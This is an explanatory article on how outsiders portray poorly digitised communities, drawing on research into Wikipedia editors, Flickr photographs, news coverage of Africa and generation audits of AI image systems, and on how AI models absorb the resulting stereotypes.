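# Outsider-authored portrayals of poorly digitised cultures and the stereotypes AI models learn from them

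## What is an outsider-authored portrayal?

An outsider-authored portrayal is a description or picture of a community by someone who does not belong to it, such as a foreign correspondent's report, a charity's photograph, a traveller's blog or an encyclopedia article by a volunteer on another continent. AI models learn from such material along with everything else on the web, and some of what they produce resembles it. In spring 2025, Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator from 2023, for pictures of a person from Papua New Guinea getting groceries, taking a flight or being at work. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (2025) reports that the people in the pictures repeatedly appeared shirtless and in face paint. The same generator showed British people in office wear at work and aprons in the kitchen.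 Some Papua New Guineans do paint their faces, mainly for festivals, but very few do so to take a flight.

### Outsiders, members and the people in between

An *outsider* is someone who describes a community without belonging to it. A *member* identifies as part of the community and is recognised by it, so a claim of descent that the community rejects is not enough. Neither term implies a judgement of quality, since both outsiders and members can describe a community well or badly.

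A *poorly digitised community* is one whose own writing, speech and images are scarce online in a form that software can process. Its newspapers may exist only on paper, for example, and its songs may never have been recorded. Often its language is a *low-resource language*, one with little usable digital text. Internet access is a rough proxy for this scarcity, because people who are offline can't upload anything, though a well-connected community may still publish mostly in English. In Papua New Guinea, about 19 per cent of people used the internet in 2024, according to the World Bank's *Internet users for Papua New Guinea* series. The Internet Society's *Papua New Guinea* profile gives an average of 76 per cent for Oceania, though Australia and New Zealand presumably pull that figure up. The same profile puts the cost of a basic internet package at 11.6 per cent of average income.

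Many of these communities live in the *Global South*, the usual name for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. Ghosh and colleagues put the term in scare quotes because many Western readers still associate it with backwardness. The term also doesn't reliably identify which communities are poorly digitised. Many indigenous communities in the United States and Australia are poorly digitised even though they live in rich countries. India has an enormous online population, but little circulates about some of its regions.

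The line between outsider and member is unclear in practice. In her July 2009 talk *The Danger of a Single Story*, the Nigerian novelist Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie recalled visiting the village of her family's houseboy, Fide, as a child. Her mother had told her only that Fide's family was very poor. When his mother brought out a patterned basket that his brother had woven, Adichie was startled that anyone in the family could make something. She and Fide's family were all Nigerian, but she was a professor's daughter from a university campus, and in that village she was close to being a foreigner. Similarly, Ghosh and three co-authors all grew up in India, but they could not explain why image generators kept showing people from India's Northeast in red clothes.

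Diaspora writers raise a different difficulty, because a member of a culture may be writing for outsiders. *Fabula* (2026), a study of an AI storytelling tool built with writers, includes an interview with a writer of South Asian origin who asked whether to imagine English-language readers in South Asia or readers in America and Europe. In this writer's experience, the American market expects a sparer style. Local staff of foreign charities face similar pressure. A Malawian photographer employed by a British charity may come from the village in the picture, but if staff in London commission the photograph, choose the frame and write the caption, the portrayal is at least partly outsider-authored.

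Translators also share in authorship. Another writer in the *Fabula* interviews objected that nobody can "just translate" the *Dastan-e-Amir Hamza*, a huge cycle of adventure tales known in Persian and Urdu, into English. Someone has to decide what to explain and what to cut. An outsider's English article about Hausa farmers is still an outsider's article after someone translates it into Hausa. In cases like these, it is more useful to ask who controlled a portrayal, and for which readers, than who wrote, photographed or filmed it.

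### Four kinds of portrayal

*Exoticism* over-represents a few striking features of a culture, which makes the portrayal less accurate, as when an illustrator shows a bank clerk in Port Moresby at her desk in ceremonial feathers. *Deficit framing* describes a community mainly by what it lacks or suffers, as when a magazine introduces a town of 40,000 people only through its broken pump and malaria cases. Deficit framing includes *white-saviour images*, which show a white outsider rescuing passive people of colour, and *poverty porn*, critics' term for imagery that displays poor people's suffering to win attention or donations.

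*Flattening* shows a varied community as if its members and places were all alike, as when a schoolbook illustrates "life in India" with a single village street. A *benevolent stereotype* is a generalisation that sounds like praise but still reduces a group to a type, as when a brochure calls the people of an island vibrant and resilient. Whether a word like "resilient" stereotypes people depends on its context. In her talk, Adichie praised the resilience of Nigerians just after complaining about failed infrastructure and a failed government. Unlike the brochure, she was explaining what people had to be resilient against.

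These kinds overlap. The shirtless shopper from Papua New Guinea is exotic, and he is also flat because he appears in every scene. But flat portrayals aren't always stereotypes. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) treat flattening as narrowness, and count it as stereotyping only when the narrow content matches a recognisable trope. If a generator put the same birch table into every picture of Finland, the pictures would be flat but not very stereotypical.

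Portrayals of different communities can also resemble each other. *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (2026) examines stories that five models wrote on 125 topics for 193 nationalities. When the researchers masked the words with cultural associations, which made up only 9 to 17 per cent of the text, they could no longer tell the nationalities apart. The models had changed the names and other surface details but reused the same narrative templates.

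### Corpus, caption, tuning, audit

A *training corpus* is the collection of text, or of images with captions, from which a model learns. A language model begins with random numerical settings. For each passage in the corpus, it predicts the next word, and the training program adjusts the settings to make the actual next word a little more probable. After billions of steps, the model's output reflects which words tend to appear together in the corpus. The procedure needs no information about who wrote a sentence, so a tourist's remark about a village trains the model in the same way as a villager's.

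A *caption* is the text that accompanies an image. In a web corpus it is often the "alt text" that a page's author supplies for blind people's screen readers. An image generator learns from captions which visual features go with which words. If a visitor photographs a painted dancer at the Mount Hagen show, a festival in the highlands of Papua New Guinea, and uploads the portrait as "Papua New Guinea man", it enters the training data as a picture of a man from Papua New Guinea, with no mention of the festival. Ghosh and colleagues worried that their own paper could add to the problem, so they planned to blur the images in its public version in case someone scraped them, along with their captions, to train another model.

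*Safety tuning* is training, done after the main phase, that teaches a model to avoid harmful or offensive output. Typically people, or another model following written rules, compare candidate answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. This changes what the model tends to produce but not the corpus. Attempts to correct bias can go wrong. *Back to the Communities* (Kiden, Peter and colleagues, 2025) cites Google's Gemini, which produced racially diverse Nazi soldiers because its makers had pushed for diversity regardless of what the user had in mind.

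In a *generation audit*, researchers send a model many prompts that differ in one respect, such as the country, then count or code the outputs and compare them. Urman and colleagues used this method to study a step that most users never see, in which a commercial image system has a language model rewrite the request before the image is generated. They wrote 280 everyday scenes, such as "a living room", and submitted each one once in English with no country named and once for each of 31 pairings of a language with a place, for a total of 8,960 prompts per system.

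To put a number on flattening, they looked at the words that the rewriting added for each place and averaged two shares:

- the share of the added vocabulary that was distinctive to that place;
- the share of the 280 scenes in which at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words appeared.

A place scores high when the same few local words recur in scenes about different topics, such as housing, policing and holidays. The tests covered DALL-E 3 in January 2025, and Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5 in spring 2026. In all three systems, the rewriting left the United States closest to the default used when no country is named, and added recognisable stereotypes for non-Western places. These findings apply to the systems as they were when tested, since providers can change them at any time.

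### The older argument about who describes

Critics and novelists argued about outsiders' descriptions long before image generators existed. Edward Said's *Orientalism* (1978) examined how British, French and later American writers had portrayed the Middle East. Said used "Orientalism" to mean an academic field, a habit of thought that splits the world into East and West, and the institutions through which the West claimed authority over "the Orient". In his account, all three share exteriority, meaning that the writer stands outside the place and explains it to readers at home. His best-known example is the French novelist Gustave Flaubert, whose meeting with the Egyptian courtesan Kuchuk Hanem produced an influential model of the Oriental woman. She never described herself. Said wrote that Flaubert "spoke for and represented her", and that he could do so because he was foreign, male and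 comparatively rich.

Writers of such descriptions also borrowed from one another. Gérard de Nerval, another French writer, copied passages word for word from Edward Lane's book on the Egyptians to describe village scenes in Syria. He relied on Lane's authority even though Lane had been writing about a different country.

Machine-written text can have this exteriority too. In *InsideOut*, Wan, Chen and Chang (2025) had five language models write interviews between a reporter and local people in ten countries, without specifying the reporter's nationality. Another model, chosen for its agreement with two human annotators, judged whether the reporter came across as an insider or an outsider. It classed the reporter as an outsider in 5 to 21 per cent of the scripts set in the United States, depending on which model wrote them, and in 73 to 94 per cent of those set in Papua New Guinea. The figures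 are dated, since the scripts were written by GPT-4o and four small open models from 2023 and 2024.

In *Orientalism*, Said rejected outright the idea that only members of a community should describe it, and he denied that insiders have any necessary privilege. He also complained that books and journals in Arabic were full of second-hand claims about "the Arab mind". He thought Arab students who trained in the United States carried these clichés home, while Western scholars still treated the students as "native informants", useful for information but without much power in the field.

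Kiden and colleagues ran workshops with 59 people from 19 countries and concluded that members of a culture must be the ones to evaluate pictures of it. This conflicts less than it seems to with the earlier position, which is about writing portrayals rather than judging them. But if Said was right about how widely the clichés had spread, a panel of members will still accept some of them.

Historians have attacked the link Said drew between description and empire. Robert Irwin objected that German scholars led the field for much of the nineteenth century without German colonies in the region. Said had already conceded in *Orientalism* that he neglected the Germans, but argued that they had the same intellectual authority over the East as British and French scholars. That reply makes colonial rule less essential to his argument than it first appears.

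The Kenyan writer Binyavanga Wainaina (2005) presented the complaint as mock instructions in *How to Write about Africa*. A review in the *London Review of Books* describes them as meant for travel writers, journalists and aid workers, who are to "treat Africa as if it were one country" and to show that Africans have rhythm deep in their souls. The Starving African can have no past and can speak only of her suffering. The author is the hero who carries the babies, which makes the outsider the real subject of the portrayal. Writers are told never to mention African writers and intellectuals. They are also told to leave out ordinary domestic scenes, which is why asking an image generator for someone buying groceries is such a good test. Because the essay is satire, it cannot show how common these habits were, only that they were familiar enough to parody.

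Adichie emphasised the number of stories told about a people and the power to make one of them definitive. A student once told her it was a shame that Nigerian men were abusers like the father in her novel. She replied that she had just read *American Psycho* and that it was a shame young Americans were serial killers. She would never have believed this, because she had read many other American books, whereas the student had apparently read only one Nigerian novel.

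Adichie says the problem with stereotypes is "not that they are untrue, but that they are incomplete". The only novel the student had read was by a Nigerian, yet it still became a single story. A professor found Adichie's own work not "authentically African" because its characters drove cars and were not starving, even though she is Nigerian. Her remedy was Chinua Achebe's "balance of stories", which depends less on who wrote each story than on how many there are and which ones people come across.

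## Who writes and photographs poorly digitised communities?

The student who judged Nigerian men by one novel had read a Nigerian author, but someone who looks up a Nigerian town online will often read a page written by people who have never lived in Africa. Counting how much of the web comes from members of each community is nearly impossible, but researchers have made partial counts for Wikipedia, the photo site Flickr, African news outlets and development journals. Most of these counts use location as a stand-in for membership, so a Ghanaian nurse who edits Wikipedia from London counts as an outsider and a Dutch aid worker who edits from Accra counts as a local.

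### Wikipedia's editors

In *Digital Divisions of Labor and Informational Magnetism* (2015), Graham, Straumann and Hogan of the Oxford Internet Institute mapped where people were when they edited Wikipedia articles about places, and concluded that cheaper internet access had not produced equal participation. The data covered about 708,000 articles in 44 languages, from Wikipedia's start in 2001 to February 2013, according to the University of Oxford's *Study maps how the world view is 'shaped by Wikipedia editors'* (2015). People in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Italy made 45 per cent of the edits, Motherboard reported.

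One comparison from this research has been reported in two ways. The university's press release says that the Netherlands had more Wikipedia *editors* than all of Africa, and Motherboard quotes the same wording. Graham's later posts compare *edits*. The Oxford Internet Institute's *The geography of Wikipedia edits* (2016), which covers every language edition in the last quarter of 2014, reports that Africa made 1.3 per cent of the world's edits, fewer than the Netherlands alone. Europe made 35.2 per cent and North America 23.6 per cent. Another Oxford Internet Institute map, of average monthly edits in 2014, shows Africa only slightly behind the Netherlands. Both versions could be true, but they make different claims, because one person can make thousands of edits. The version about edits is safer to repeat because it has published figures behind it.

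More recently, Anusha Alikhan of the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, said that two per cent of editors are from Africa, according to SciDev.Net's *African science and tech 'missing' from Wikipedia* (2025). In January 2026, the foundation also described steady growth in African contributors, according to the News Agency of Nigeria's *Wikipedia highlights Africa's role in global knowledge*. Growth is plausible, since Graham noted that Africa's share of edits had been below 1 per cent a few years before 2014. But the difference between the newer figure of two per cent and the earlier 1.3 per cent is not evidence of growth, because the first measures editors and the second measures edits. Editions in African languages have very few people to maintain them. The Swahili Wikipedia has about 50 active editors for more than 200 million speakers, according to the MacArthur Foundation's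 *A Path to a World Where Everyone Can Share*.

### How local editors end up outnumbered

Graham's *Visualising the locality of participation and voice on Wikipedia* (Oxford Internet Institute, 2014) reports that about three quarters of the edits to articles about Europe, North America and Oceania came from within the same region. For Latin America, the Middle East and North Africa, and Sub-Saharan Africa, the share was about a quarter. Worldwide totals don't show who writes about a region, because Africans, for example, could in principle write most of the articles about Africa and little else.

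That quarter is a rounded figure for three regions combined. For Sub-Saharan Africa alone, the Oxford Internet Institute's *Digging deeper into the localness of participation in Sub-Saharan African Wikipedia content* (2014) gives a local share of 16 per cent. Relatively high local shares in South Africa, Uganda, Mauritius, Rwanda and Zimbabwe raise that average considerably.

Little of Wikipedia's content about Sub-Saharan Africa was locally contributed because the region had too few editors, as Graham explained in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Explaining locally-contributed content in Wikipedia about Sub-Saharan Africa*. Those editors did not lack interest in their own region. They devoted 67 per cent of their edits to it, not far below the 73 to 80 per cent that editors in Asia, Europe and North America devoted to theirs.

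Suppose that people in a region make 1,000 edits, 670 of them about the region, and people elsewhere make 100,000 edits, 2,000 of them (2 per cent) about the region. Locals have then made 670 of the 2,670 edits about the region, or 25 per cent. If locals made all 1,000 of their edits about the region, their share would rise to only a third. If they instead made twice as many edits, with the same proportion about the region, their share would rise to 40 per cent.

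The real imbalance was larger. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Informational Magnetism on Wikipedia* (2015), Sub-Saharan Africa received 10.7 times as many edits from outside as it made to articles about other regions. In the example, locals make 330 edits about other places, so at that ratio outsiders would make about 3,530 edits about the locals' region. Locals would then make 670 of the 4,200 edits about their own region, or 16 per cent. This matches the separate figure for Sub-Saharan Africa, so "about a quarter" was too high.

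An additional problem in the Middle East and North Africa was that most edits from the region were about other parts of the world. Graham and colleagues use the term "informational magnetism" for the pull of rich, well-documented places on editors elsewhere. They found it in poorer regions generally, which makes Sub-Saharan Africa's 67 per cent an exception. Graham suspected that thin coverage discourages people from adding more, perhaps because they assume that few readers are interested. Broadband increased participation, and its effect kept growing as countries passed about 450,000 connections.

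All these figures are grouped by region rather than by community, so an editor in Cape Town who rewrites an article about a village in Mali counts as local. *Not at Home on the Range* (2019) also found that rural places have less local content than cities, even per person, on Wikipedia and similar volunteer projects. Many poorly digitised communities are rural, so a regional average probably overstates how much they have written about themselves.

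Location data can also make insiders look like outsiders. *A Taxonomy of Knowledge Gaps for Wikimedia Projects (Second Draft)* (2020) explains that Wikimedia can infer an editor's country quite accurately from an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. But the address doesn't show where the editor grew up. Eugene Agbor Egbe, a Cameroonian engineer, has trained more than 1,000 engineers from five African countries to write for Wikipedia. He also lectures at Paderborn University in Germany. If he wrote an article about Cameroon from his office there, it would appear to come from a German editor.

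### The news and research that editors cite

Local editors are constrained too, because Wikipedia articles summarise published sources. Someone in Lilongwe writing about a Malawian district depends on what newspapers and journals have already printed. *Not at Home on the Range* cites earlier work by Sen and colleagues, who found that articles about places in poorer countries and in countries with weaker publishing industries had fewer local editors and referred to fewer local sources.

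A third of the coverage of Africa in African news outlets came from non-African sources, according to *How African media covers Africa*, a report by Africa No Filter, which campaigns against stereotypes of the continent. The organisation surveyed 38 editors and analysed 60 outlets in 15 countries in September and October 2020. The French agency AFP supplied 14 per cent of the stories about other African countries, the BBC 9 per cent, Reuters 4 per cent and Al Jazeera 2 per cent, according to Global Voices' *African media perpetuating harmful stereotypes about the continent, report finds* (2021). African agencies supplied very little.

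African outlets relied on agency copy mainly to save money. Of those surveyed, 63 per cent had no correspondents in other African countries, and editors said that agency copy was cheaper than keeping a full newsroom and reporters abroad. A Zambian paper's news of Senegal may therefore come from Paris.

Still, African sources supplied about two thirds of the coverage, even though these figures concern what African outlets publish about *other* African countries, where foreign agencies should matter most. Agency stories aren't always the work of outsiders either. AFP's reporter in Dakar may well be Senegalese, though the agency decides which stories to sell and, according to Global Voices, its main audience is in Europe. African authorship also doesn't guarantee a better portrayal, since half of the editors agreed that the articles they ran contained stereotypes. The supply of African-produced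 stories has grown since the survey, and Africa No Filter now runs its own wire service, Bird Story Agency, with 127 outlets.

Outsiders play a larger part in academic research, at least in development studies. *Underrepresentation of developing country researchers in development research* (Amarante, Burger and colleagues, 2021) classified articles published between 1990 and 2019 in the field's top 20 journals. Among articles about a particular developing country or region, 62 per cent had only authors based in rich countries, 22 per cent had only authors based in developing countries, and 16 per cent had both.

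Across all topics, the share of articles written entirely by researchers based in developing countries stayed at around 15 per cent for three decades, while the share written by mixed teams rose from 2 per cent in 1990 to 18 per cent in 2020. Researchers are classified by the first institution they list, so a Kenyan economist at Oxford counts as Northern. That probably makes the research look more foreign than it is. But a professor in Nairobi counts as Southern, even though she may be an outsider to the herders she studies.

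Between 2016 and 2020, 63 per cent of submissions to the *Journal of African Economies* had lead authors in developing countries. The journal accepted 27 of these 1,402 papers, or 2 per cent, compared with 11 per cent of papers from rich countries. Three other journals that shared their data had smaller gaps in the same direction.

At one of these, *Economic Development and Cultural Change*, almost the whole gap arose before peer review. Editors rejected 79 per cent of papers from developing countries without sending them to reviewers, compared with 57 per cent of papers from rich countries. Of the reviewed papers, the journal accepted 23 per cent of those from developing countries and 25 per cent of those from rich countries.

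These figures can't separate prejudice from differences in quality. Amarante and colleagues list weaker research training, English proficiency, professional contacts and funding as plausible causes, along with a culture of exclusivity in economics. Editors at the *Review of Development Economics* rejected papers from developing countries for plagiarism more often than papers from elsewhere. They also rejected some papers, regardless of region, for being too specific to one country. That rule could work against local researchers, whose advantage is often knowing one country very well.

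### Encyclopedia entries about Native Americans

National figures are even less informative about indigenous peoples in rich countries, since an edit from Arizona may come from a Mohave or from anyone else in the state. The evidence here comes from surveys and individual disputes. In *How Wikipedia Erases Indigenous History*, Kyle Keeler (2023) cites a Wikimedia survey in which 0.1 per cent of US editors were Native, 0.5 per cent were Black and 89 per cent were white. At least some of these figures are out of date. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia is missing people and perspectives* (2025) reports that 3 per cent of US editors in the 2024 survey were Black, compared with 14.2 per cent of the population.

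Keeler, then a doctoral student at the University of Oregon, followed an argument about the article on Andrew Jackson, the US president who signed the Indian Removal Act of 1830. In August 2022 an editor proposed calling the policy "ethnic cleansing" instead of "forced removal". The editor who had written the second-largest share of the page replied that removal was tragic but necessary. Editors wrote more than 40,000 words over three months before "ethnic cleansing" was added to the article.

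A few people can have a lot of influence over such pages. One editor had written almost a quarter of the articles on Washington, Jefferson and Grant. Editors also decide which sources are good enough. The Jackson article had cited Dina Gilio-Whitaker, a Native (Colville) scholar who had published on the subject, but editors removed the citation because they did not consider her work a "strong citation".

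However, Native editors, with allies, run a project on the indigenous peoples of North America, where non-Native participants defer to them in disagreements. They have written new biographies of Native historical figures and added "ethnic cleansing" to the article on the Trail of Tears, the forced march of the Cherokee and other nations.

Keeler chose these cases to make an argument, so they can't show how often such disputes occur or how they usually end. He wrote about the subject again in a 2024 article for *Settler Colonial Studies*, and Tamzin Hadasa Kelly (2024), a Wikipedia editor, wrote to the journal alleging several factual errors and an undisclosed conflict of interest. Native editors are few, but they do overrule outsiders. Kelly describes in the letter a user who complained to Wikipedia's administrators in February 2023 of "bullying by Native tribes" after an indigenous editor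 named Yuchitown had reversed his edits.

Even a sympathetic editor may have little to work with except older descriptions by outsiders. *Writing Irataba*, an article in *American Anthropologist*, describes how an anthropologist helped write the Wikipedia biography of Irataba, a nineteenth-century leader of the Mohave people of California and Arizona. The anthropologist observes that most Wikipedians who write about Native Americans are white Anglo-Americans. In 2015 the group writing the biography had to reconcile Wikipedia's rules about acceptable sources with inadequate historical and anthropological records. An article written this way can be an outsider's summary of another outsider's ethnography. The anthropologist concluded that the profession has a duty to correct its predecessors' mistakes because the public now encounters them in an encyclopedia.

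### Photographs on Flickr

Flickr matters more than its present popularity suggests, because it supplied every image in COCO, a standard dataset for training computer vision systems. In *Flickr Africa*, Naggita, LaChance and Xiang (2023) searched the site for the names of 54 African countries, covering February 2004 to February 2022. They kept the images with geotags, which are coordinates meant to record where a picture was taken.

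Searching by country name alone would have been misleading. Only about 5 per cent of the results for "Chad" were geotagged in Chad, while more than half were geotagged in the United States, presumably because Chad is also a man's name. The most common location for "Guinea" results was Papua New Guinea.

The researchers then searched for four European countries with populations similar to those of four African ones. For each of the eight, they drew 2,000 images at random and compared the geotag with the home location on the photographer's profile. They report the results as the percentage change from the local share to the foreign share, which takes some unpacking. For Sierra Leone the change was +169 per cent, so foreigners took 2.69 pictures for each one by a local. If every picture counts as one or the other, the foreign share is 2.69 out of 3.69, or about 73 per cent. The same conversion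 works for five of the other countries:

| Country | Reported change | Share by foreigners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Djibouti | +335% | 81% |
| Central African Republic | +272% | 79% |
| Sierra Leone | +169% | 73% |
| Switzerland | −31% | 41% |
| Cyprus | −49% | 34% |
| Finland | −49% | 34% |

The African photographs in these samples date mainly from 2004 to 2012, and the Swiss ones from 2004 to 2006. When Naggita and colleagues repeated the comparison with all the images they had collected, the share taken by foreigners rose to about 81 per cent for Sierra Leone and 58 per cent for Switzerland. The paper's contrast between African countries photographed by foreigners and European ones photographed by locals therefore holds for the samples, but the whole collection does not support it for Switzerland.

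The difference in volume is more striking. Switzerland and Sierra Leone have similar populations, but the search returned 129,518 geotagged images for Switzerland and 7,303 for Sierra Leone. Applying the broader shares to these totals gives roughly 54,000 pictures of Switzerland by locals and 1,400 of Sierra Leone by locals, a ratio of nearly 40 to one. A country can therefore have many pictures by its own people even if tourists also take a great many.

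The method has some weaknesses, several of which Naggita and colleagues acknowledge. A Sierra Leonean who lives in London and photographs her cousin's wedding in Freetown counts as a foreigner. Users can change or delete geotags, and only 14 per cent of the images found for Sierra Leone had one. The researchers searched with English country names, so they may have missed pictures labelled in other languages. The study also covers only Flickr. Sierra Leoneans may have taken far more pictures of Freetown than foreigners have, but if they share them in private WhatsApp groups, a search of the public web won't find them.

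## Do outsiders describe these communities differently from members?

Foreigners took most of the Flickr photographs of Sierra Leone, but the photographs aren't necessarily misleading, since a Dutch tourist and a student from Freetown can take the same picture of the same beach. To show that outsiders distort, researchers have to compare how outsiders and members portray the same subject. They have more often counted themes in foreign coverage alone, particularly newspaper coverage of Africa.

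### Conflict and crisis in foreign news

Some foreign editors used to openly encourage exotic stories. In March 1960, a *New York Times* editor named Freedman congratulated the correspondent Homer Bigart on his expertise in "sorcery, witchcraft, cannibalism and all the other exotic phenomena indigenous to darkest Africa", according to Africa in Fact.

A much larger body of evidence covers recent decades. In *Afro-Pessimist or Africa Rising?*, Bleich, Chugh and colleagues (2020) analysed 139,012 articles containing the word "Africa", "African" or "Africans", published between 1994 and 2018 in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *USA Today*. Software checked every word against eight lists of positive and negative terms and gave each article an average score. For comparison, the researchers also scored 48,135 randomly chosen articles from 17 American newspapers,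 and set the scale so that these articles had an average of 0 and a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 1.

The Africa articles were only modestly negative, averaging −0.14. If the scores in both sets followed bell curves of the same width, a random article mentioning Africa would be more negative than an ordinary one about 54 times in 100. The tone hardly improved, from −0.16 in 1994 to −0.11 in 2018.

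Two thirds of the articles contained a word related to conflict, the theme by far the most strongly associated with a negative tone. About a fifth mentioned disease and a fifth mentioned poverty, and both themes had weaker associations. For disease, this is partly because many articles discuss laboratories and test kits in clinical language. But readers probably remember periods of heavy coverage better than typical coverage. In October 2014, the month with the most articles, 58 per cent mentioned Ebola and the average tone score fell to −0.55.

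The figure of two thirds exaggerates how much of the coverage was about war, because the list of conflict words includes "police" and "trial". The search also missed reports that named a country but never used the word "Africa". Articles that named particular countries had an average tone of −0.44, compared with 0.11 for the others, presumably because American newspapers mostly name a country such as Burundi when something has gone wrong there. This gives little reason to expect that more specific coverage would be less negative.

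The choice of topics may now be a bigger problem than crude wording. In a 2024 index of how global news outlets cover Africa, scores for avoiding stereotypes ranged from 80 per cent for *The Economist* to 97 per cent for Xinhua, China's state news agency, Bizcommunity reported. Scores for diversity of topics were much lower, from 29 per cent for *The Washington Post* to 57 per cent for *The Guardian*. Many outlets covered only a few African countries, according to IJNet's *New index assesses how leading news providers cover Africa*.

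### How much evidence is there?

Martin Scott of the University of East Anglia thinks scholars know far less about foreign coverage of Africa than they claim. His paper *The myth of representations of Africa* (2017) reviews 163 English-language studies of American and British media, all of them studies published between January 1990 and April 2014. More than half dealt with at least one of six countries: South Africa, Rwanda, Sudan, Kenya, Sierra Leone and Somalia. Another 28 countries had no study of their own.

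Of the 19 studies of Rwanda, 18 were about the 1994 genocide and its aftermath, and 13 of the 15 studies of Sudan dealt only with the Darfur crisis. Because the researchers chose to study coverage of these events, they were bound to find a lot of violence in it.

The studies also covered a narrow range of media. *The New York Times* appeared in 38 of the 43 studies of American newspapers, while only one study examined *The Sun*, one of Britain's most popular papers. Seven studies examined charity campaigns, and two examined travel magazines and websites. Scott therefore found little systematic evidence about the travel writers and aid workers whom Wainaina mocked.

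Scott also traced how scholars turned modest findings into sweeping ones as they cited each other. One researcher had analysed a month of headlines in two British newspapers, and a later book called this "a rigorous discourse review of the media". The scholars were mostly outsiders themselves. The lead author was based in the United States or Britain in 71 per cent of the studies and in Africa in 13 per cent.

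Scott concludes that nobody knows how most of Africa is portrayed most of the time, which does not mean that the portrayals are fair. A later analysis by Bleich and colleagues fills part of the gap, but 81 per cent of its articles came from *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*, which researchers already knew relatively well.

The belief that coverage is relentlessly negative can also produce new distortions. Scott cites a 2013 Oxfam campaign to "make Africa famous for its epic landscapes, not hunger". This image is more flattering, but readers learn just as little from it about daily life.

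### Three accusations against Western newspapers

In the doctoral thesis *Beyond Afro-pessimism?*, Nothias (2015) tested three common accusations against Western newspapers: that they keep writing about "darkness" and "tribalism", treat Africa as one country, and rely on Western voices. Nothias analysed articles from the British and French press between 2007 and 2012 about anniversaries of African independence, mostly the fiftieth.

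The articles gave little support to the first accusation. Words related to tribalism appeared in 8 per cent of them and words related to darkness in 6 per cent. The coverage was still gloomy. Political or social instability featured in 55 per cent of articles and violence or death in 49 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for progress and achievements.

The second accusation had more support. In 47 per cent of the articles, the writer blurred African countries together, for example by presenting one country's troubles as typical of the continent. Even praise could have this effect. The *Financial Times* welcomed Ghana's election with a headline calling its democracy "a rare model for Africa", which praised Ghana at the expense of other African countries.

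However, a third of the articles were about the whole continent from the start, which is unsurprising when so many countries were celebrating the same anniversary. Without them, the share falls to about 20 per cent. Sometimes journalists generalise because they lack local figures. Aislinn Laing, who covered southern Africa for *The Telegraph*, could not find out how many elephants were killed there each year, so she had to use figures for all of Africa. Entertainment may be vaguer than news. IDS's *The single sided story of Africa* cites a report in which 44 per cent of American television shows and films that mentioned Africa named no particular country.

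The evidence did not support the third accusation as it is usually stated. Africans made up 61 per cent of the people quoted in the British press and Westerners 32 per cent, while in the French press each group made up 48 per cent. But journalists used different verbs to introduce quotes from the two groups. Assertive verbs such as "explain" make a speaker sound reliable, while expressive verbs such as "complain" or "claim" make a speaker sound emotional or defensive.

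| Share of quoting verbs | African speakers | Western speakers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| French press, assertive | 22% | 58% |
| French press, expressive | 40% | 11% |
| British press, assertive | 5% | 23% |
| British press, expressive | 13% | 7% |

Most of the remaining verbs in the British press were neutral, such as "say". Politicians made up 45 per cent of the African speakers, so some of the gap may reflect journalists' distrust of African leaders rather than of Africans in general. But politicians were also the largest group among the Western speakers.

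In a 2018 article on 282 pieces from eight newspapers, Nothias concluded that the evidence did not support the three accusations he tested. He tested whether newspapers do these things *systematically* or *predominantly*, which is a demanding standard. Almost half of the articles blurred countries together, so the practice was common even if it may not have been systematic. Anniversaries also invite writers to discuss the whole continent and quote presidents, so the rates could be quite different in ordinary news.

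In *How not to report on Eastern Congo*, Nothias accuses Western media of inaccuracy, oversimplification and racial bias. He also co-founded the Africa Stereotype Scanner, which, according to Stanford PACS, helps writers find clichés in their own drafts.

### What six labels miss in a photograph

The evidence from photographs at first seems to favour outsiders. Naggita and colleagues paid crowd workers to label 16,000 Flickr images, 2,000 from each of four African and four European countries. Three workers answered six yes-or-no questions about each image, such as whether it contained people or showed a natural setting, and the researchers kept the majority answer.

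Nature appeared in 64 per cent of the pictures of African countries and 63 per cent of those of European ones, although the researchers had suspected that the African pictures would show more of it because foreigners took so many of them. The shares taken outdoors (78 and 79 per cent) and in public (90 per cent for both) were also nearly equal. Only the presence of people varied much between countries, from 33 per cent of images of Djibouti to 69 per cent of images of Sierra Leone.

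These labels are too coarse to detect a stereotype. A bride outside a church in Freetown, a barefoot child at a standpipe and a commuter in Helsinki would all get the same six answers. The questions don't cover clothing, wealth, activity or caption, so a collection that showed every Sierra Leonean as destitute and every Finn as prosperous could still pass as balanced.

The main comparison is also between continents rather than between local and foreign photographers. Naggita and colleagues suggest that people from similar backgrounds may have taken the pictures in both places. If so, the similarity is evidence about Flickr's users and doesn't show what most Sierra Leoneans would choose to photograph.

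Equal shares can also represent very different numbers of images. About 10 per cent of the images from each continent showed a household or other private setting. If that share held for all the geotagged images in the collection, roughly 700 from Sierra Leone and 13,000 from Switzerland would show such settings.

### Reporters covering their own country

International news agencies allow a more direct comparison, because local and foreign journalists cover the same events for the same employer. *International news and the image of Africa* (Bunce, 2014) draws on 51 interviews with correspondents in Kenya, Uganda and Sudan between 2007 and 2011. Thirteen of Reuters' 16 text stringers in East Africa (journalists on contract, not staff) were reporting on their own countries.

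Local journalists did sometimes choose different stories. A British producer at Al Jazeera English planned to illustrate rising food prices with a story set in Nairobi's slums. His Kenyan colleague pointed out that the middle class was suffering too, and suggested a supermarket instead.

The disagreements sharpened after Kenya's disputed election of December 2007, when violence killed more than 1,200 people. Kenya's mainstream media avoided naming ethnic groups and described clashes between "communities", while British media presented the violence largely as tribal hatred. Kevin Mwachito, a Kenyan journalist at the BBC, recalled editors in London asking for a Kikuyu and a Luo, members of two of the groups involved. Western journalists usually won these arguments in the international newsrooms, since no Kenyans held management posts and editors made decisions in seconds.

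The Kenyan version wasn't simply more accurate. The International Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, said the violence had "a serious ethnic character", which readers could have missed if newspapers never named the groups. Some African journalists at the BBC also wanted to hold back a story about a private meeting that threatened the peace deal.

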